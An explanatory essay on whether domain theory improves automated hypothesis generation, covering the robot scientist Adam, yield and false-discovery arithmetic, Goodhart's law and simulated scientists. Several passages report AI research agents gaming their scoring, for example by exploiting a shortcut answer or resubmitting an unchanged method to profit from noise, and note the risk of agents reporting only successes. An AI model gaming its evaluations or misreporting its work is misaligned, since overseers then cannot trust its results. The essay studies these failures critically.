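# Does theoretical prior knowledge raise the yield of automated hypothesis generation?

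## What is being compared, and how yield is measured

Automated hypothesis generation is the use of computer programs to propose testable statements about the world, and usually to help test them. The practice goes back to the 1960s, when a Stanford team began work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Researchers now use such programs in biology, chemistry, mathematics, social science and AI research itself. Some programs start from a theory of their domain, in the form of laws, mechanisms or rules taken from experts. Others generate hypotheses exhaustively or at random and rely on tests to select the good ones. People have argued for decades about which approach finds more for the same money, and part of the argument persists because the two sides count different things.

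Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, define hypothesis generation as the development of testable statements from observations, existing knowledge or theory. A generator proposes a hypothesis, chooses a test, runs it, and updates its picture of the domain before it proposes again. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists much the same steps but adds that the system has to deduce what a hypothesis implies before it can design an experiment. In a closed-loop laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on earlier results and robots carry it out, while in other settings a person still does some of the work.

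### Which gene makes the enzyme?

Biochemists know that baker's yeast contains certain enzymes, because the reactions those enzymes drive take place there, but not which of the yeast's several thousand genes encode them. King and his colleagues built a robot called Adam to find out.

*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how the robot scientist Adam generated hypotheses about yeast genes. For each enzyme without a known gene, Adam looked up the genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and turned each match into a hypothesis. One of these was that the gene YER152C encodes the enzyme 2-aminoadipate transaminase.

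*Representation of research hypotheses* (Soldatova and Rzhetsky, 2011) describes how the robot Adam tested a hypothesis about what the same gene, YER152C, encodes. Adam could not observe this directly, so it tested the hypothesis by growing yeast. From a model of yeast metabolism, a network in which enzymes link one chemical compound to the next, Adam deduced that, if the hypothesis held, adding any of three particular compounds should restore the growth of yeast that lacked the gene. For each compound, it then compared four cultures: yeast without the gene and normal yeast, each with and without the compound.

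Theory shaped this procedure in three places. First, it limited the hypotheses that Adam could express. Each one paired one yeast gene with one class of enzyme, and the metabolic network determined which enzymes lacked a gene. Programs that search for equations use a similar device. Lagramge, a system from 1997, takes a grammar that specifies which terms may occur together in an equation. Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Scientific Discovery*, report that the grammar let Lagramge solve problems that its predecessor could not. But the program can never find a law outside the grammar, however long it runs. *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (2026) raises the same concern about language-model systems that write hypotheses into fixed templates, because the template limits what the system can propose.

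Theory also set the order of the search. If yeast has 6,000 genes, 13 enzymes allow 78,000 gene–enzyme pairs. Adam tested 20 of them, chosen by sequence similarity. Soldatova and Rzhetsky add that Adam's selection procedure favoured hypotheses that were probable, informative and cheap to test. Adam would never have tested a yeast gene that resembled none of its counterparts in other organisms.

Finally, theory governed which tests Adam ran and how it interpreted the results. Adam chose experiments to minimise the expected cost of eliminating all but one hypothesis, and it calculated that cost using predictions from the metabolic model. One mistake also came from the model. Adam predicted that the gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase, and growth tests with 11 compounds supported this. But the gene's product is part of a protein kinase, a kind of enzyme that regulates metabolism, and this role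 could explain the same growth pattern. The model did not include regulation by kinases, so Adam had no rival explanation to test. Sparkes and colleagues count the conclusion as incorrect but allow that the gene may have both functions.

Human geneticists have had similar trouble. Kell and Oliver (2004), in *Here is the evidence, now what is the hypothesis?*, ask why hypothesis-driven work had missed the roughly 40% of genes that were found only through whole-genome sequencing. They suspect that molecular biologists missed them by designing experiments with yes-or-no readouts, such as growth or no growth, when many of the genes plausibly had only quantitative effects.

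### Prior knowledge and learned guidance

A theoretical prior is domain knowledge that a system has before its search starts and uses to shape the search. Learned guidance comes from results obtained during the search. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes Adam as combining prior knowledge of a metabolic pathway with the results of its own experiments, so Adam used both. The distinction matters because a system can improve steadily without any theory. For example, a program with no theoretical prior can start by testing random compounds, fit a statistical model to the results, and have plenty of guidance by its fifth round.

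Language models complicate this. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, a system for finding patterns in social data that treats a language model as a probability distribution q(H) over hypotheses H. Because of the model's training, some hypotheses are already more probable than others when it is given only a description of the problem. During the search, ExperiGen shifts the distribution by giving the model a summary of the data and the hypotheses that have passed so far. The part of the shift that comes from the accepted hypotheses is learned guidance.

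The starting distribution q(H) counts as a prior because it comes first, but nobody wrote it down. It mixes established laws with things that people merely tend to write, and experimenters cannot easily remove it to measure its contribution. If the finding appeared in the training text, q(H) may already contain the answer, and an apparent discovery would then be recall.

Experimenters can withhold what a system learns during its search. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) reports an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributed. A language model proposed candidate models of some data, while separate numerical machinery fitted them, weighed the evidence and designed the next experiments. The ablation switched two kinds of feedback to the language model on or off: how strongly the evidence favoured each candidate, and where each candidate's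 predictions missed the data. Prediction error ended highest with neither kind and lowest with both. The feedback therefore added something that the language model's training had not supplied. The ablation does not show how much the knowledge from training contributed, because all four versions had it.

### Why "no prior" is rarely literal

Someone who tests every yeast gene in turn has still chosen the unit to test (single genes), the outcome to measure (growth) and the nutrients to supply. Kell and Oliver, who defend data-driven science, concede that "nothing is completely value-free". King similarly notes that people generally provide the problem, the representation of inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success for predictive systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

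The same caution applies to experiments that claim to compare guided with unguided search, where it helps to ask exactly what one side knew that the other did not. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) started some AI agents from a human researcher's idea and let others choose their own direction. The human ideas brought no improvement. But every agent had access to a survey of the existing literature, and they warn that the comparison tests who should set the direction, not whether human ideas help.

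### Hits, truths and costs

The verifier is the experiment, proof checker, benchmark or human judge that decides whether a hypothesis passes. The hit rate is the share of tested hypotheses that pass, whether or not they are true. Of Adam's 20 hypotheses, 12 passed, a hit rate of 60%. That rate alone cannot show that theory helped, because it comes without a hit rate for randomly chosen genes to compare it with.

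The false-positive rate, which is the share of false hypotheses that pass the test, is easy to confuse with the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted hypotheses that are false. The false discovery rate depends heavily on how many of the tested hypotheses are false. Estimating either rate requires some check beyond the original verifier. For Adam, manual experiments verified three of the 12 conclusions, and a literature search found evidence for six more.

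Yield is the number of findings that are both true and new per unit of resources used, whether those are experiments, money or computing time. Published evidence for a conclusion makes it more likely to be true but less clearly new.

One method can have a higher hit rate than another but a lower yield. Suppose two laboratories each have $10,000 and use a test that costs $10 per hypothesis, detects every true hypothesis and passes 10% of false ones. The guided laboratory spends another $490 per hypothesis on expert time and simulation, and half of its hypotheses are true. The brute-force laboratory spends nothing on choosing hypotheses, and 2% of them are true. Assume every true finding is new.

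| | Guided | Brute-force |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses tested | 20 | 1,000 |
| True hypotheses found | 10 | 20 |
| False hypotheses that pass | 1 | 98 |
| Hit rate | 55% | 12% |
| False discovery rate | 9% | 83% |
| True findings per $1,000 | 1 | 2 |

The guided laboratory has a much higher hit rate than the unguided one but makes half as many true findings on the same budget. Its proposals are true 25 times as often (an enrichment of 25), but guidance makes each tested hypothesis cost 50 times as much. If a test cost $1,000 instead of $10, the same guidance would yield about three true findings for $10,000, against an average of 0.2 without it. Guidance yields more true findings when a test costs more than about $20.

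The brute-force laboratory also has 98 false findings along with its 20 true ones. Retesting all 118 would cost $1,180 and leave about 10 false ones, so its yield would still be much higher. Retesting works only if the second test errs independently of the first. Repeating Adam's growth experiments on YIL033C would have led to the same wrong conclusion each time, because the fault lay in how Adam interpreted the results.

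Often the verifier measures a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what the researcher wants to know. Adam's instruments measured the cloudiness of a culture as a proxy for growth, which was itself a proxy for the action of a gene. Proxies can mislead. Sengupta and colleagues describe earlier systems that scored hypotheses by predictive accuracy and accepted the claim that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" marks a speaker in the US Congress as a Republican. The phrase was associated with whichever party held the majority, and the effect reversed in other sessions.

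A degenerate hypothesis scores well but is trivial, redundant or an exploit of the scoring. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. On mathematics problems, one agent scored well without using the weaker model by choosing the most frequent answer, which is often correct. Chen and colleagues caught agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a better score from noise in the scoring. Yield should exclude such entries, even though a hit rate counts them as successes.

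### Two expectations

The classic case for knowledge is Lenat and Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). Their "knowledge principle" holds that a program performs a complex task well mainly "because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". Without such knowledge, the space of possible solutions is too large to search. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the returns to added knowledge to rise steeply until a program reached the level of a competent practitioner, then flatten. They also held that even formulating a task requires some minimum of knowledge. They acknowledged that the expert systems of their day failed abruptly when a problem went beyond their knowledge.

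In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research: "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but argues that the gains then plateau while computation keeps getting cheaper.

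The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because one concerns what works on a fixed budget and the other concerns what happens as the budget grows. It is less certain how far Sutton's examples apply to science. The rules of chess determine who has won, with no experiment needed and no false positives. A typical experiment on Adam ran for four days, and faster processors would not speed up the growth of the yeast. The analogy is much closer where a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof.

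The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied within a week that the supposedly general systems contain a lot of human design. People designed the front end of the standard image-recognition networks of the time to handle objects appearing anywhere in the picture. They also chose the architecture and put their knowledge into the labels on the training images. Brooks wanted all the resources counted, including human ingenuity. His reply does not refute the chess and Go results, but it implies that a measure of yield should count the design work behind a brute-force search as well as the expert time behind a guided one.

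The accounting matters a great deal for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, some of which AI agents now carry out. Wen and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in this research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. When proposals are easy to generate, a wide search makes sense, provided that the verifier can be trusted. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that it can in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers rely on proxies and on human judgement that is systematically flawed for some of the tasks involved. In most fields later work exposes earlier errors, but in alignment an over-optimistic assessment could put a misaligned system into use before anyone noticed the mistake. A sound theory might keep many false hypotheses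 away from a weak verifier, but a theory with the same blind spots as the verifier would let them through, as Adam's model did with YIL033C.

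## Formal arguments: when a prior helps, when it hurts, and how false positives grow

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a program without bias cannot learn anything beyond the data it has seen. By bias he meant any reason for preferring one hypothesis to another when both fit the data. Suppose three yes-or-no properties define eight kinds of compound, and a chemist has tested six of them. The two untested kinds can be active or inactive in four combinations, all consistent with the results so far. Each untested kind is active in two of the combinations and inactive in the other two, so a program that weights all four equally has no basis for a prediction. A preference for short rules might break the tie, as might a theory of how the compounds work.

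Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, prove a version of this for search. They define bias as the difference between a search's average chance of success per query and the chance under uniform random sampling. An unbiased search therefore does no better than random sampling, almost by definition. Their conservation result is more informative. It shows that any algorithm's bias sums to zero over all possible targets of a given size, so an algorithm that favours some hypotheses must disfavour others to the same total extent. The bias can come from sources other than theory, because the search in their framework also receives evaluations of the points it has tried and can learn from them.

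### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms perform identically after the same number of distinct tests, when averaged equally over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. On this average, an algorithm that always moves toward better scores does no better than one that always moves toward worse ones. This is because, when every assignment is equally likely, the scores of tested candidates carry no information about the scores of untested ones.

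Wolpert and Macready warn that the existence of structure in a problem does not justify choosing a particular algorithm unless someone knows the structure and builds it in. Their theorem does not support the broader claim it is often cited for, that each field needs its own specially designed method. They say that no class of problems a practitioner faces will have the flat distribution that the theorem assumes. The theorem also counts only distinct tests and ignores the time an algorithm spends choosing them.

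In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that a general preference for simplicity helps models learn many kinds of data, even when their built-in structure doesn't match the problem. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. At most about one in 500,000 possible datasets can be compressed by 20 bits or more, but real datasets compress far more than that. They also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned, although the tables have no spatial structure. Even language models with random weights favoured simple sequences of numbers.

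These results weaken the argument that a program needs a theory of its particular domain. But they concern prediction from existing data, and do not show that Adam could have used a preference for simplicity to choose which of 78,000 gene–enzyme pairs to test first.

### When a theory beats uniform search

Whether to use a theory to guide the search depends on how much it would help if it were right and how likely it is to be right. Let b be the share of hypotheses that are true under uniform search. Suppose a theory raises that share to k × b when it is right, and that none of its proposals are true when it is wrong. If the theory is right with probability p, a guided test has probability p × k × b of finding a true hypothesis, compared with b for an unguided test. Guidance therefore raises the yield if p is greater than 1/k.

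With a 20-fold enrichment, the theory needs only a 5% chance of being right to break even. It narrows the search to a twentieth of the space, and a twentieth chosen at random would contain any given truth 5% of the time. This is consistent with the conservation of bias, which implies that a restriction chosen without knowledge gains nothing on average.

The rule assumes that guided and unguided tests cost the same, that the theory is wholly right or wholly wrong, and that the searcher never changes course. The first two assumptions are easy to relax. If guidance makes each tested hypothesis c times as expensive, the threshold becomes c/k. For the two laboratories with $10,000 each, c was 50 and k was 25, so the threshold was 2 and no amount of confidence in the theory could have justified its cost. If a wrong theory still finds truths at some fraction w of the uniform rate, the threshold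 falls to (1 − w)/(k − w), which is about 2.6% for k = 20 and w = 0.5. Apart from its cost, a theory does no harm if its errors only scatter its proposals at random, and it does worse than random search only if it steers the search away from the truth.

A cautious searcher can reserve a share e of the tests for unguided proposals. When the theory is right, the expected yield as a multiple of uniform search is (1 − e) × k + e, which is 18.1 for k = 20 and e = 0.1. When the theory is wrong, the reserved tests still yield truths at a tenth of the uniform rate. The table gives expected yields as multiples of uniform search.

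| | Theory right | Theory wrong | 50% chance it is right | 2% chance it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Theory only | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 90% theory, 10% uniform | 18.1 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.46 |

Keeping a reserve of unguided tests never gives the highest expected yield. If p is above 1/k, each unguided test lowers the expected yield, and if p is below 1/k, the searcher should drop the theory altogether. A reserve can therefore be justified only by what the searcher learns from it.

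Guided tests are enough to expose a completely wrong theory, provided that the test is dependable. If 1% of all hypotheses are true, a fifth of the proposals from a correct theory with k = 20 are true, and 20 failures in a row would happen only about 1% of the time. A theory that covers half of the truths is much harder to catch, because its proposals keep succeeding. Only unguided tests can find the other half. If a tenth of all tests are unguided, they find one of these excluded truths in about every 2,000 tests, ten times more slowly than uniform search would. Adam had no unguided tests, because it proposed only genes that resembled known ones.

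### How many accepted hypotheses are true

The argument so far assumes that tests accept every true hypothesis and reject every false one. Real tests make both kinds of error, so the prior also affects how credible the results are. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) derives the share of accepted findings that are true from three quantities: the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the power of the test (the share of true hypotheses that pass), and the false-positive rate.

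Take 10,000 hypotheses, a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. If one hypothesis in 1,000 is true, there are 10 true ones, of which 8 pass, and 9,990 false ones, of which about 500 pass. Only 1.6% of the accepted hypotheses are true. If one in 10 is true, 800 true hypotheses pass along with 450 false ones, and the share is 64%. In general, with prior probability π, power 1 − β and false-positive rate α, the share is

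π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α].

Ioannidis writes the formula with the odds R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses, so a probability of 1 in 10 is an R of 1/9. Passing a test multiplies these odds by power divided by the false-positive rate, which is 16 here. A theory that makes rare true hypotheses 20 times as common among the candidates multiplies the odds by about 20, slightly more than passing one extra test does.

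Brute-force search can achieve the same improvement through replication. If 1 in 1,000 hypotheses is true at the start, requiring a second independent positive test raises the share of true hypotheses among those that remain to about 20%, and requiring a third raises it to about 80%. The repeats are cheap, as they were for the brute-force laboratory, but about half of the true hypotheses fail at least one of the three tests. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, extended Ioannidis's analysis to replication and also found that it raises the share.

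Replication does much less to correct what Ioannidis calls bias. Of the analyses that should have failed, a share u are reported as findings anyway because of flaws in design, analysis or reporting. A defective verifier could have the same effect in an automated search. Even with no chance errors (power of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0), the share of accepted hypotheses that are true is only R/(R + u). If u is 1% and one hypothesis in 1,000 is true, that share cannot exceed 9%, however much data each test uses. A better prior can raise this ceiling. If one hypothesis in 10 is true, it is 92%.

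Ioannidis's framework treats every hypothesis as either true or false, and it requires a prior probability that nobody knows exactly. Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* that his model severely understates the evidence that studies can provide, which makes the proof of his title partly circular. Ioannidis replied in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007) that the equations accept any significance threshold and work with or without bias. The dispute is mostly about what to assume for medical research, and an automated search can set its own threshold. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022) dropped the true-or-false assumption in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* and simulated effects of every size. Unlikely hypotheses, low power, bias and selective publication together still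 produced a high proportion of false positives.

### Testing many hypotheses at once

A laboratory that tests 1,000 false hypotheses at a false-positive rate of 5% should expect 50 to pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.005% here. The chance of one or more false passes is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

The correction reduces power. A one-sided test with normally distributed errors that detects a certain effect 80% of the time at the 5% level detects it only 8% of the time at the corrected level. Restoring the power to 80% takes about 3.6 times as many observations per hypothesis. The required sample then grows slowly with the number of hypotheses, reaching about 6.2 times the original for a million hypotheses.

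A theory that cuts the list from 1,000 hypotheses to 50 lowers the multiple from 3.6 to 2.5. How much work this saves depends on whether each hypothesis needs its own experiment. If every hypothesis needs its own cultures, as Adam's did, the laboratory runs 20 times fewer tests and each is about 30% smaller. If one dataset serves for all the hypotheses, as when geneticists compare thousands of variants in the same group of people, the only saving is that the dataset can be about 30% smaller. Even a correct theory then saves fairly little, and a wrong one can still remove the true hypothesis from the list.

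The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni's correction, allowing some false findings in return for more power. It sets a target for the false discovery rate, say 10%, and ranks the m results from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the hypothesis were false. It then finds the last result whose p-value is at most 10% × rank/m, and accepts everything up to that point. The procedure is nearly as demanding as Bonferroni's correction when very few hypotheses are true, and becomes more lenient as true ones become common. A guided search therefore benefits both from testing a larger share of true hypotheses and from a more lenient threshold. The standard guarantee that the false discovery rate stays within the target requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence.

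Both corrections need an accurate count of the hypotheses tested. Ioannidis notes that readers of a published study usually cannot tell how many analyses its authors tried first. Software can log every attempt, but neither correction works if an agent discards its failures and reports only the rest.

### Why the best score is too high

Many automated searches score all the candidate hypotheses and keep the best one, without testing whether each one passes. The winner's score will usually be too high, because a candidate can come first through luck as well as merit. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an illustration by the decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler in which three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat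 It* puts the figure for 30 options at about 2. For 150 it is about 2.6, and for 1,000 about 3.2.

These figures assume equally good candidates and independent, normally distributed errors. Both assumptions tend to exaggerate the problem. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* after finding a mistake in their original simulation. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves, for models compared over a series of results, that real differences can only reduce the bias.

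Errors are often correlated too. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) notes that testing each candidate on separate items makes the errors independent, while testing them all on the same items typically makes the errors positively correlated. An unusually easy set of shared questions raises all the scores together without favoring any one candidate. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the best of 150 candidates exceeds the mean by 1.3 standard deviations, compared with 2.6 when errors are independent.

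*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same reasoning to systems in which a language model repeatedly proposes changes and keeps the best. If real differences account for a share h² of the variation in candidates' measured scores, then on average the same share of the winner's measured lead over the other candidates is real and the rest is noise. With an h² of 0.2 and 150 candidates, the winner appears to lead by 2.6 standard deviations but really leads by about 0.5. The formula assumes normal distributions and fresh test data for each round.

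Choosing the top scorer is still sensible if all the candidates are measured equally well. Errors arise when the system treats the top score as the candidate's true value, especially when most proposals do harm. If a change makes things worse by an amount e, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e, a system that accepts every apparent improvement will accept the change 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is too favourable by 1.53e on average, so a loss of e looks like a gain of about 0.5e.

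One remedy is to retest the top-scoring candidate on new data. Another is to pull every estimate toward a prior expectation, with the noisiest estimates pulled most strongly. This requires a prior on how good candidates usually are, which a system can estimate from its own earlier rounds without any theory of the domain.

### How a search drifts toward degenerate hypotheses

A retest removes noise but not a flaw in the scoring, and a wide search is likely to find such a flaw. Suppose an ordinary proposal's score equals its true value, which varies between proposals with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One proposal in 1,000 instead scores 5 because it exploits a flaw, though its true value is 0. The search keeps the proposal with the highest score.

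| Proposals | Chance that an exploit wins | Average score of winner | Average true value of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 5.0 | 0 |

The score rises throughout, but the true value peaks and then falls to that of a random proposal, so someone who watched only the score would miss the decline.

Learning from the top-scoring proposals makes this happen much faster. Suppose the proposals in each large batch resemble the top-scoring 1% of the batch before. All the exploits are in that 1%, so their share of the proposals rises from 0.1% to 10% in a single round. In the next round, they fill the top 1%. This can happen without any intent to cheat, as long as some proposals exploit the flaw, they outscore those that don't, and the search copies what scores well.

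This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, following an earlier classification. The ordinary winner's curse is an example of the mildest mechanism, which requires only an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal.

The severity of the effect depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the proxy score as true value plus error and study the effect of increasingly strict selection. If the errors are independent of the true value and large ones are extremely rare, with a frequency that falls faster than any exponential, the expected true value grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are only moderately rare, and the true values are not, the selected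 candidates end up no better on average than random ones, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. But Kwa and colleagues caution that light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and that real errors are probably not independent of true value.

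Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection on the proxy still improves the goal, even though the proxy becomes less informative among the remaining candidates. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low true values, and the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. This is a single, specially chosen distribution, but it resembles the case of degenerate hypotheses, where the proposals with the largest scoring errors often have no content. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that in such cases it may be critical to stop maximising the measure.

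A theory can help by rejecting exploits before anyone scores them. If a rule removed 95% of the exploits in the table and kept all the genuine proposals, the search could make about 20 times as many proposals before running the same risk of choosing an exploit. But prior knowledge can also supply exploits. A language model trained on descriptions of the usual tricks for a benchmark may propose them much more often than a random generator would. Judged by the scores, the model would then seem to produce a much larger share of true proposals, even though that share had not changed.

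### Better tests or more candidates

If the verifier matters this much, it may be better to improve it before widening the search. Scannell and Bosley (2016) quantified this trade-off in *When Quality Beats Quantity* to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010 while screening became far cheaper.

In Scannell and Bosley's model, each candidate has a score on a laboratory test and a real usefulness in patients. The two follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation ρ, which they call the test's predictive validity. Candidates that score above a threshold go forward, and a drug counts as a success if its real usefulness exceeds a second threshold. Greater screening capacity allows a stricter first threshold. With 1,000 candidates for each place, only the top thousandth go forward.

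Scannell and Bosley then calculated what share of the chosen candidates would succeed. Over much of the range they examined, raising ρ by 0.1 improved that share more than testing ten times as many candidates, and sometimes more than testing 100 times as many. When ρ was very low, testing several orders of magnitude more candidates hardly raised it.

A simpler calculation from the same model shows why. The expected usefulness of the best-scoring candidate is ρ times the expected maximum score, which grows slowly, from 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 candidates to 3.9 for 10,000. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases expected usefulness by 20%. To get the same increase by adding candidates, a laboratory that screens 1,000 would have to screen nearly 12,000, and one that screens a million would have to screen about 200 million.

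Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good test. With thresholds that pass the top tenth each time, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 with usefulness needed 14 candidates for each success. Two tests at 0.7 needed 33 and three at 0.6 needed 70, and the single test still selected more reliably. Adding a second test can lower the share of successes if it correlates strongly with the first test but weakly with usefulness. Agreement between two tests is therefore weak evidence that either is valid.

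The model assumes that good candidates are rare, at most about one in ten, and that the same correlation holds across the whole range of scores. Scannell and Bosley obtained mostly similar results with other distributions. With a positive ρ and normal distributions, more screening never makes the winner worse, so the model leaves out the exploits that ruined the search in the table above. A test can correlate well with the truth over ordinary candidates and still fail completely at the extreme scores that a search selects.

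In Scannell and Bosley's equations, the final ratio of good to bad candidates is the starting ratio multiplied by a factor for each test. A theory that enriches the starting set 20-fold therefore multiplies the final ratio by 20, as long as its errors are independent of the tests' errors. Scannell and Bosley deliberately set aside how to choose the starting candidates, so their results do not show that a good test matters more than a good theory. Theory can also improve the test itself. They count an expert's intuition as a decision tool with its own predictive validity, and suspect that drug companies have given too little weight to experts' judgement of their tests.

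Predictive validity is hard to measure. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, point out that only a tiny fraction of candidates ever reach human trials, and that all of these have already passed the earlier tests. Nobody finds out how many of the rejected candidates would have worked. Any search that checks only the proposals it selects has the same problem. Where a definitive check is practical, the unguided reserve can also be used to estimate how well the routine test works, by putting a random sample of proposals through both tests regardless of score.

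## Simulated scientists: random experiments against theory-motivated ones

A scientist who runs only the experiments that a theory recommends may never find out where else the theory fails. Nobody can measure how much this harms real science, because that would require comparing the theory with the full truth, which is known only in a simulation. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman placed simulated scientists in an invented world and compared seven ways of choosing experiments. The scientists who chose at random ended up with the most accurate theories. The study circulated as a preprint in 2022, and the final version appeared in *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026).

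### How the simulation works

The hidden truth is a set of clusters in a space with many dimensions. Dubova and colleagues suggest picturing an unknown species of alien. Each dimension is something a scientist could measure, such as height, brain size or score on a memory test. Each cluster is a multivariate normal distribution, in which these properties vary together in a particular way. To run an experiment, a simulated scientist (an agent) fixes the value of one dimension, say brain size, and the program draws the other values from the hidden clusters.

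An agent's theory is a small autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each observation into a few numbers and then reconstructs the observation from them. A network that compresses ten measurements into three numbers can recover all ten only by learning how they vary together, for example that tall aliens are usually heavy. The theory's error is the difference between the reconstruction and the observation. Agents adjust their networks after each new observation, and they share observations or theories.

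The strategies differ in where an agent runs its next experiment. Under the five that use theories, the agent picks an earlier observation, for instance one that its theory explains badly, and experiments close to it. A novelty-seeking agent experiments far from its earlier observations, and a random agent experiments anywhere.

In their first study, Dubova and colleagues ran 9,060 simulations, in which each group of agents made 300 observations. They varied the number of clusters and dimensions, the size of the group, the way agents communicated, the number of properties an agent could measure and the complexity of its theory. They scored every theory on the data the agents had collected and on a representative sample of the truth, which the agents never saw. The table gives each strategy's average error relative to random choice, in units that are meaningful only within the model, after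 allowing for the other differences between runs.

| Strategy | Where the next experiment goes | Error on own data | Error on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | Far from the agent's earlier observations | +158 | +262 |
| Disagreement + falsification | Near an observation that fits badly and divides two agents' theories | −282 | +582 |
| Falsification | Near an observation that the agent's theory explains badly | −276 | +657 |
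| Disagreement | Near an observation on which two agents' theories disagree | −405 | +667 |
| Disagreement + confirmation | Near an observation that fits well and divides two agents' theories | −431 | +720 |
| Confirmation | Near an observation that the agent's theory explains well | −433 | +1,228 |

### Better on their own data, worse on the truth

Agents using any of the five theory-motivated strategies explained their own data better than agents that chose experiments at random, but they explained the truth worse. Agents that sought confirmation did best on their own data and worst on the truth. Dubova and colleagues attribute this reversal to the theory-motivated agents collecting less varied or less representative observations, which were easier to explain. Novelty-seeking agents collected varied observations, but too many unusual ones.

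An invented example shows how a theory can fit an agent's own data well and the truth badly. Suppose the truth has ten equally common clusters, and a confirming agent's theory has an error of 1 on two of them and 10 on the other eight. The agent takes 90% of its observations from the two clusters it understands and the rest at random. Its average error is then 1.7 on its own data and 8.2 on the truth. A second agent samples at random and has a theory with an error of 5 on every cluster, so its average error is 5 on both. Because the agents see only their own data, the confirming agent's theory looks almost three times as good to them.

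The 10% of random observations in this example comes from the simulation, where every strategy except random started with ten random observations and then made a tenth of its experiments at random, much like the mixed strategy with a 10% reserve. The reserve did not close the gap. The agents added these observations to the rest of their data, where the easy cases outnumbered them. A group that had kept its random observations apart and scored its theories on those alone would have measured them more fairly.

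Dubova and colleagues found evidence against ordinary overfitting, in which a theory that matches its data too closely predicts other data badly, as the explanation. Across all the simulations, groups that scored well on their own data also tended to score well on the truth, whereas overfitting would have made the best scorers on their own data do worst on the truth. The order nearly reversed only when they compared strategies. A group could therefore use its own results to compare itself with another group using the same strategy, but if it used them to choose a strategy, it would pick confirmation, the worst of the seven.

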